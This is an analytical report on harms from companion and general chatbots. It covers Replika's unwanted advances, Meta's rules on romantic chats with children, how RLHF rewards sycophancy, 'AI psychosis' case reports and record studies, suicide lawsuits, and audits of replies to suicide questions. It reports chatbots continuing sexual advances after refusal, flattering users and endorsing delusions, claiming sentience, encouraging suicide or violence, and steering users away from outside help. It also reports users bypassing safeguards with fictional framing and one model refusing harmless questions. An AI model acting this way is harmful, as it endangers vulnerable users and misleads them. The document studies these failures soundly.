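| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

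Sexual misconduct was the most common form of harassment, with 1,678 excerpts. It mostly consisted of advances that the user had refused or objected to. Some of these users thought of Replika only as a friend, and some were under 18. In several examples, Replika continued after a clear refusal.

None of these percentages is a rate among users. People post screenshots of chats that are funny, shocking or upsetting, and rarely post ordinary ones. Suppose an app has a million conversations and makes an unwanted advance in 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. If users post one in 20 of those and one in 1,000 of the others, the forum receives 500 posts about advances and 990 about everything else. Advances then make up 34 per cent of the posts, although they occurred in 1 per cent of the conversations. The percentages can also be too low, because some people are too embarrassed to post a sexual exchange.

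The harm categories are also broad enough to include Replika calling the French Open a golf tournament, or a violent scene that a user provoked by handing it an imaginary gun. Most of the "privacy violations" are remarks suggesting that Replika was watching the user, which a language model can produce without watching anyone. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm, since it flagged about 30 per cent of its excerpts, while the two researchers found harm in 23 per cent of their random sample.

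The collection establishes that Replika made unwanted advances many times, to many people. Its last posts date from 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Luka had shut down erotic roleplay early that year amid complaints about the advances, then restored it for some users a month later. Finding out how Replika behaves today would require a new audit.

### Chatbots that talk to children

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and one example of an acceptable reply admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but they forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

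Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. But according to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the examples were probably not one employee's mistake. The document cannot show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children in this way.

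Most of the evidence against Character.AI consists of allegations. Kentucky sued the app's maker and its two founders in January 2026. The state alleges that chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations and encouraged drug use, and that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever date of birth a user typed. It also alleges that children could bypass a tool for parents by changing the email address on their account. The company has said it "always prioritized safety for all users".

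In October 2026, Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its lawsuit, which alleges that chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The conversations date from 2025, and only some allegedly involved children. Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). This is mildly reassuring about the current app, which has extra safeguards, but it is weak evidence about what the chatbots wrote a year earlier.

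By February 2026 Meta and Character.AI had both barred minors from their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Character.AI's ban covers open-ended chat, but under-18s can still use a feature that generates stories. Kentucky alleges that children can still get into the chats by entering a false birth date. The Illinois Attorney General says whoever buys the bankrupt company could reverse the restrictions.

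Age limits on apps do not cover talking toys, which companies make for children too young to have a phone. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of several of these toys. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices with them. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales. The testers were adults who kept some conversations going for a long time, so the results do not show that children had heard such things from the bear. In January 2026 security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 chats between children and toys made by another company, Bondu, which fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

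### How much more vulnerable children are

The evidence for claims about children's vulnerability varies widely in quality. Surveys directly support the claim that many young people confide in chatbots. In one survey cited in Kentucky's complaint, 38 per cent of students agreed that talking to AI was easier than talking to their parents. Journalists and researchers have got past age checks by entering false birthdays, which is direct evidence that young people can too.

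The complaint also quotes a health advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warns that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. Some experiments with younger children are consistent with this. In a 2018 experiment, children aged seven to nine often repeated wrong answers given by a group of small robots, while adults did not. But that experiment used physical robots and younger children, so its results may not apply to teenagers using chatbots. The advisory is more cautious later on, saying that adolescents "may struggle" to tell simulated empathy from real understanding and "may" be unaware of a system's intent to persuade.

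Zhang and colleagues' claim that companions damage children's ability to form relationships is an inference from research on abusive human relationships, which can impair social skills when they occur in childhood. The effect of a chatbot might be much weaker, because a child can close an app but cannot leave an abusive parent. It might also be stronger than adult studies suggest, because children have less experience of friendship to compare it with. Some teenagers describe relying on chatbots too much, but their accounts do not show what happens to their friendships in adulthood. Researchers would have to follow children for years to find out, and companion apps built on large language models have not existed for long enough.

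This uncertainty matters more for some proposals than others. A ban on all companion chat for under-18s would take something away from teenagers who find it helpful, so the case for it depends heavily on the inferred harms. But a company that lets a chatbot flirt with an eight-year-old is taking unfair advantage of the child even if no researcher ever measures a lasting effect, because a child that age cannot understand what is going on well enough to agree to it.

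## Flattery, distorted judgement and delusions

A chatbot can distort someone's judgement by agreeing with them too often, even when nobody is trying to sell them anything or keep them talking. For most people the harm may be minor, such as failing to apologise when they should. But psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. In these cases it is much harder to establish what the chatbots contributed.

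### Why training on ratings rewards agreement

Sycophancy comes largely from the stage of training in which people compare replies. Engineers usually convert these comparisons into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two replies. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them, so equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance. Suppose a user mentions a mistaken belief, and raters prefer a reply that goes along with it to one that corrects it 60 times out of 100. To match those choices, the agreeable reply needs a reward advantage of

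ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Further training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of that training, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the chatbot originally agreed with the mistake half the time, a β of 1 would raise that to 60 per cent and a β of 5 to 88 per cent. This example gives every agreeable reply the same reward. In practice rewards vary, and a few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

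Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or dispute the chatbot's first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

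Training on ratings therefore doesn't make a chatbot more sycophantic about everything. But raters could look up the answers to these questions. Their wish to be kind may affect ratings more when there is no answer to look up, such as when a user asks whether it was right to walk out of a sister's wedding.

Raters may also favour agreement because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if so, ratings from the person who asked the question should produce more sycophancy than ratings from a stranger. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

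In principle, developers could cancel the advantage in the example above by subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every reply that endorses the mistake. But it is hard to build a program that reliably detects such replies, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a chatbot can endorse that belief just by answering as if it were true.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

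Reddit users can be wrong, and because the paper used only posts they had condemned, any disagreement with them counted as sycophancy. Even so, half is a lot. The paper's finding that the models endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful or irresponsible acts is easier to misread, because it counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For the median model, those made up 1,432 of 6,560 replies, so roughly one reply in ten explicitly approved.

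The researchers then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it, and saw an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

After the live conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed after accounting for personality, demographics and attitudes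 to AI, so they were not confined to an obviously gullible minority.

Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain why users felt less need to make up with them. The researchers did not test this explanation by varying those mentions separately.

Neither experiment had a group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the other chatbot talking people out of a position they already held. The researchers also measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. In the live experiment, nobody could check who had been right. Someone who stopped blaming themselves for a quarrel that a bullying manager started, for example, may have become more accurate as well as more certain. The experiments are good evidence that agreement makes people more certain, but weaker evidence about how often the extra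 certainty is mistaken.

### How repeated agreement strengthens a false belief

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his neighbour is secretly filming him, and a chatbot tells him on five occasions that his suspicion sounds right. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. If the man assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, each affirmation triples his odds:

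1/99 × 3⁵ = 243/99 ≈ 2.45

Odds of 2.45 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 71 per cent.

But a chatbot that agrees with everything is just as likely to agree with a false suspicion as with a true one. The man's arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly treated the chatbot's agreement as evidence. The likelihood ratio is 1, so he should still give his suspicion a 1 per cent probability, however many times the chatbot agrees.

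Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. Suppose one gives an honest assessment half the time, agreeing with 90 per cent of true suspicions and 30 per cent of false ones, and automatically agrees the other half. Overall, it agrees with 95 per cent of true suspicions and 65 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 1.46. Five affirmations would then justify about 6 per cent confidence in the suspicion. Even that is too high, because it treats the affirmations as five independent opinions, when asking the same chatbot again adds little new evidence.

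Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds in which the user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim as often as their current confidence in it suggests.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
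3. The chatbot reports one of them at random or, when it is being sycophantic, reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Spirals became significantly more common when 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were, spirals occurred in half of conversations, because the user's first stated opinion then decided the outcome. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still leave out inconvenient facts.

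Calling these users "ideal Bayesians" is slightly misleading because, like the man with the neighbour, they calculate correctly but have a false idea of their source. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is as they go. These users fell into spirals much less often, though still more often than users of an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, they tended to notice the pattern and discount the replies.

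The rules of probability limit the risk to these informed users. If someone starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot picks its replies, they can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. That could still affect many people if millions use the chatbot, but it is far below the other simulation's highest rate of 50 per cent.

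The user's starting belief also matters a great deal. Each piece of evidence in the simulation changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so an undecided user needs 12 more pieces for the false claim than against it to become 99 per cent sure of it. A user who starts at 1 per cent needs 23. That user would also voice the false claim only once in 100 rounds at first, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly reinforce the truth. The simulation may be too optimistic here, because real people may ask about a frightening suspicion even if they think it is probably false.

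The model is too pessimistic in another way, since the simulated user never asks a friend or checks the neighbour's window for a camera. It therefore describes someone who has stopped talking to other people better than it describes the average user. It shows that sycophancy could produce false certainty without mental illness or faulty reasoning, but not how often this happens.

Knowing about sycophancy may also help real people less than it helps simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. His transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusions continued to worsen. On its advice, he had also increased his intake of ketamine, a drug that can cause psychotic symptoms by itself.

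### Patients with "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. A delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite conflicting evidence. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which such symptoms begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and the name can mislead because many of the reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

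The published cases often include another plausible cause besides AI use. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who used AI frequently at work and had a history of psychosis brought on by steroids and cannabis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* names substance use as a cause in its title.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a British hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her symptoms matched the messages, so the chatbot probably shaped what she believed. But she had also gone a week without sleep and had a fever, so it is much less clear that the chatbot made her ill.

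Sometimes the order of events rules out the chatbot as the trigger for a person's delusions. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after he had started treatment, though it may still have hindered his recovery.

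*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a stronger candidate for chatbot-triggered psychosis, a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history or drug misuse. However, she had been under several kinds of stress beforehand. Stress and a first episode of psychosis often occur together without any chatbot use, so her case alone cannot show whether chatbots trigger psychosis.

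### What psychiatric records contain

Researchers in Denmark and the United States have looked for more cases by searching medical notes. The Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the search found 126 patients, and that two researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions had worsened in 11. The possible harms in other cases included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or seeking company.

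The American study, by Bergson and colleagues, covered 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the researchers classed 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent, as having AI psychosis. In 64 per cent of those cases the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in 21 per cent it was the object of the delusion. That leaves about four patients in the other categories, which included cases where the chatbot seemed to trigger new symptoms.

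Both studies probably missed cases, because clinicians do not routinely ask patients about chatbots or record the answer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study and had warned of the danger in 2023, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He may be right, but clinicians who have read about AI psychosis may also be quicker to blame chatbots and so exaggerate their role in the notes. Neither percentage is a rate among chatbot users, because the researchers did not know how many patients used chatbots.

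The Vanderbilt team also found that 61 per cent of patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 per cent of those who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. One of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are looking for an explanation of strange new experiences, and a chatbot readily supplies one. Age might also explain some of the difference, since first episodes tend to occur in young adults, who also use chatbots more.

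Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But the number of cases would probably have risen even if the model had stayed the same, because the months after the release made up more than half of the study period, ChatGPT had many more users by then, and clinicians had started to hear about AI psychosis.

### What chat logs add

Medical notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to search them for 28 kinds of content.

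| Content | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of users' messages |
| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbots' messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbots' messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbots' messages |
| Any of six kinds of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbots' messages |

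The total for sycophancy is probably too high, because restating what someone has said is also an ordinary way to check understanding. The figure for grand significance is more worrying. In one example, a chatbot compared a user's idea to intellectual property worth billions of dollars.

Some users also unknowingly produced what looked like evidence that a chatbot was conscious. One asked the chatbot for a ritual text to preserve its personality, then pasted the text into new conversations. The chatbot's replies followed the text, as a language model's normally would, and the chatbot then described the result as "emergent behavior". To the user, this could look like the same conscious being returning each time.

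When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next few messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. The romantic messages may not be why the conversations lasted longer, because someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely to express affection.

The logs have no comparison group, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and all the participants had reported harm. The study therefore can't show whether the same flattery is as common in the chats of people who stay well. The language model also matched the human majority on only 78 per cent of a test sample, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The study is valuable mainly as a record of how chatbots took part in these delusions,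 often by elaborating on them.

Tests with prepared messages suggest that this behaviour is not limited to chats with people who join support groups. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT all had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to messages with psychotic content. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people used.

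### OpenAI's estimate

The largest figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania (quoted by Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics). With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI cautioned that the numbers were rough, according to The Decoder.

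Small errors matter when a condition is this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,500, it would produce about 320,000 false alarms a week, more than half of the total. The method could also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe a delusion calmly. Even a perfect count would include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. The estimate is useful for deciding how much effort to put into safe replies, but it does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill.

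### The Soelberg case

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of 83-year-old Suzanne Eberson Adams and her 56-year-old son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had believed his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him, and had discussed these fears with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby".

Soelberg posted many of the conversations online, so some of ChatGPT's replies are well documented. ChatGPT assured him that he was not insane and that his risk of delusion was "near zero". It accepted his claim that his mother had put drugs in his car's air vents, and it claimed to find symbols relating to her and a demon on a Chinese food receipt. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that his use of ChatGPT was unremarkable at first but became increasingly delusional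 over several months.

The effect of the replies is disputed. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT accepted Soelberg's every delusional idea and built it into a world that took over his life. Soelberg had a history of alcohol misuse and attempted suicide, and police reports about him went back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. This history makes it more plausible that he would have become ill anyway, but ChatGPT could still have made him worse.

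The ChatGPT replies described here endorsed his suspicions but did not tell him to attack anyone, though some headlines claimed that ChatGPT persuaded him to commit murder. The replies are strong evidence that ChatGPT reinforced a delusion, but much weaker evidence that Adams would otherwise be alive.

### Telling a trigger from a coincidence

Chatbots have so many users that some will develop psychosis by coincidence. If one in 5,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a first episode each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 160,000 people. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote. Journalists pick the most striking cases, so press coverage cannot show whether there are more cases than chance would produce.

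Illness can also increase chatbot use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and want to talk at four in the morning about a discovery that nobody else will discuss, and a chatbot is always available.

The content of a delusion is a poor guide to its cause. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long believed radio or television was sending them messages. Researchers at Vanderbilt classed 28 patients as having AI psychosis, and the same number had delusions about AI but no record of having used it. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot can reply to someone who asks whether a newsreader was speaking to them, and it can say yes and suggest what the message was.

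These explanations predict different things, which researchers could check:

| Explanation | Order of events | Comparison of users with similar non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use triggers psychosis | Heavy use comes before any symptoms | More first episodes among users |
| Chatbot use worsens psychosis | Symptoms come first, then intensify with use | Longer or more severe episodes among users |
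| Psychosis increases chatbot use | Early symptoms come first, then use rises | Any difference disappears after accounting for early symptoms |
| Coincidence | No consistent order | No difference |

Researchers could establish the order of events by matching dated chat logs to medical records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford researchers to do this. The order would still be uncertain for some patients, because the first signs of psychosis can be slight and people may hide them for months.

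Counting first episodes of psychosis would test more directly whether chatbots trigger it, but only in a very large population. In a city that normally has 300 first episodes a year, chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 30, so ten extra cases caused by chatbots would not stand out. Researchers could get a clearer answer by following people already at high risk of psychosis and recording their symptoms and chatbot use, starting before any first episode.

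The worsening of existing delusions is easier to test, and it is also what the clinical records mostly describe. Researchers could randomly assign patients who already use chatbots to usual care, either alone or with help to cut down on chatbot use. They could also compare an ordinary chatbot with one that declines to endorse delusions. Neither trial would require giving patients something doctors expect to be harmful, since both changes are meant to protect them.

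## Suicide, self-harm and violence

Most lawsuits that blame a chatbot for a death concern suicide, but in the Soelberg case a man also killed his mother. The families describe several kinds of failure, and a chatbot that avoids one may still fail in another way.

### How a chatbot can fail someone in danger

A chatbot can miss signs that a user is suicidal, because someone planning to die may never use the word "suicide". They might ask how to find a new home for a dog and, forty messages later, how to close a bank account. Each request is ordinary by itself. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

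A chatbot can also recognise that a question is about suicide, self-harm or violence and still supply harmful information, for example because the user says the question is for a novel. Companies run separate programs called classifiers to block such content, but OpenAI acknowledges that its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a message is.

A chatbot can encourage suicide because it is sycophantic or because it is playing a persona. A chatbot that tends to agree with users may agree that someone's reasons for dying are good, and one playing a lover may answer a goodbye as a character in a tragic romance would. A chatbot can similarly discourage users from seeking outside help by presenting itself as the only one who understands them. Users may find this comforting, which makes the discouragement harder to notice.

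Safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, because after hundreds of dark or romantic messages a chatbot is more likely to write another in the same style. OpenAI has said it is trying to prevent this.

Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 99 per cent of messages about suicide, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that it replies safely to 100 such messages in a row is

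0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

There is therefore a 63 per cent chance of at least one unsafe reply.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google that October. According to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, the lawsuit alleges that he had become isolated over months of sexualised conversations with a chatbot named after the "Game of Thrones" character Daenerys Targaryen, and had told it about his suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, he asked what it would say if he came home right then, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

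On its face, that reply is romantic. In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Garcia said her son believed he could join the character in its world by dying. A program that only continued the romance would have had no basis for interpreting "home" as a reference to death, but one that took account of his earlier messages about suicide might have interpreted it that way.

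According to Tech Policy Press, the lawsuit also alleges that the character kept bringing up suicide and asked whether he had a plan. Counsellors also ask about plans to judge how urgent the danger is, and they then act on the answer. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia said that the app had no way to alert an adult and that the chatbot never told her son to talk to a human.

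Character.AI called the death tragic and said it had added a self-harm resource. It also said that Setzer had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies and had written the most sexually graphic ones himself. That addresses part of the allegation of sexual abuse, but not the final exchange. Google denied any part in developing the app. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits.

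### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for homework and later told it that he was thinking about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, advised him on hiding the marks of an earlier attempt, offered to help write a suicide note and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt.

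Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count is hard to interpret without the messages, because chatbots write longer replies than teenagers do and a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. This number is more informative because it shows that the company's software had often detected the subject, so whatever went wrong in those exchanges happened after detection.

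OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he had reached out to had ignored him. OpenAI argues that he broke its terms of use and got past warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

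Both sides' main factual claims could be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous information in other replies. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but if he told ChatGPT about them, they were also a reason for more caution in its replies. OpenAI says the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company has given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot yet check either account against the full record.

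### Two lawsuits over Gemini

In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over his suicide in October 2025. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* sets out the allegations. He began using Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans, and within days the conversations resembled a romance. He came to believe that Gemini was his sentient wife. The chatbot allegedly sent him on "missions", including one to stage a "catastrophic accident" at Miami International Airport to free her. When he later said he was afraid of dying, it allegedly replied, "you are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive."

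Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The lawsuit alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and no human intervened. Both can be true, since a model can mention a hotline without alerting staff. But a referral does little if the next message returns to the story in which dying is a journey. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims are about the chatbot's output rather than its design.

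The second case concerns a 13-year-old girl from North Carolina, called Emma in the lawsuit, who survived. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its laptops, but she could still reach AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the family's lawyers, alleges that by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with AI Mode. The chatbot allegedly told her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

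On 17 March the school's monitoring software, a separate program, flagged a document titled "Funeral", and the school told the student's parents, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Her mother logged in to her account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened. The software might also have flagged an essay on a Roman funeral, but checking a false alarm of that kind takes a school only a few minutes.

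Google says it is reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. In the week the lawsuit became public, Google announced that it would turn off some AI tools by default for students, but not AI Mode. The complaint says Emma had no history of mental illness. If that is true, an earlier illness is a less likely explanation than in Raine's case, though many things besides a chatbot can distress a 13-year-old.

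### The Windsor Castle intruder

Companion AI had appeared in a serious criminal case before any of these deaths. On 25 December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Police arrested him before he reached her. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise".

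Chail pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence in October 2023. Prosecutors presented the messages in open court, which makes them stronger evidence than quotations in a complaint. The messages show that Replika encouraged him, but they are weak evidence that it gave him the idea. He had earlier applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family, and the judge found that he had murderous thoughts before he became psychotic.

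The case matters for foreseeability because the sentencing came four months before Setzer died. By the time of the sentencing, anyone who followed the news could have described how a companion might affirm a dangerous plan simply by staying agreeable and in character. Another warning had come in March 2023, when a Belgian widow shared her husband's chats with a companion on Chai. He had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation, in which the chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that he could save the planet by sacrificing himself.

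A company that recognises a threat of violence must still decide whom to tell. In February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly discussed going to the police, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not amount to a credible or imminent plan. OpenAI changed its guidelines after the shooting. A lower threshold for reporting might have led police to visit the shooter in time, but it would also send them to many people who write violent fiction or say things they don't mean.

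### How chatbots answer test questions

Court cases involve a few extreme conversations, so audits are a better guide to how chatbots usually respond.

The best-known test of 2025 came from RAND, an American research institute. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from requests for statistics to requests that could directly help someone die. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 responses answered it directly.

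ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all avoided direct answers to the riskiest questions, but Fortune (2025) reports that they were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions that the researchers regarded as warning signs. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as requests for basic statistics. Those refusals are also failures, because a worried parent or a student may need the answer.

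The RAND test used single questions, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over weeks of conversation. It also counted direct answers, a rough measure of safety. A chatbot could coldly decline to answer and leave someone feeling worse, or it could answer a factual question and then gently ask why the person wants to know.

OpenAI published its own results in October 2025, after updating GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. In automated tests on suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77 to 91 per cent, according to The Decoder. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that the new model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in a comparison of 630 responses. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen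 because they were likely to go wrong.

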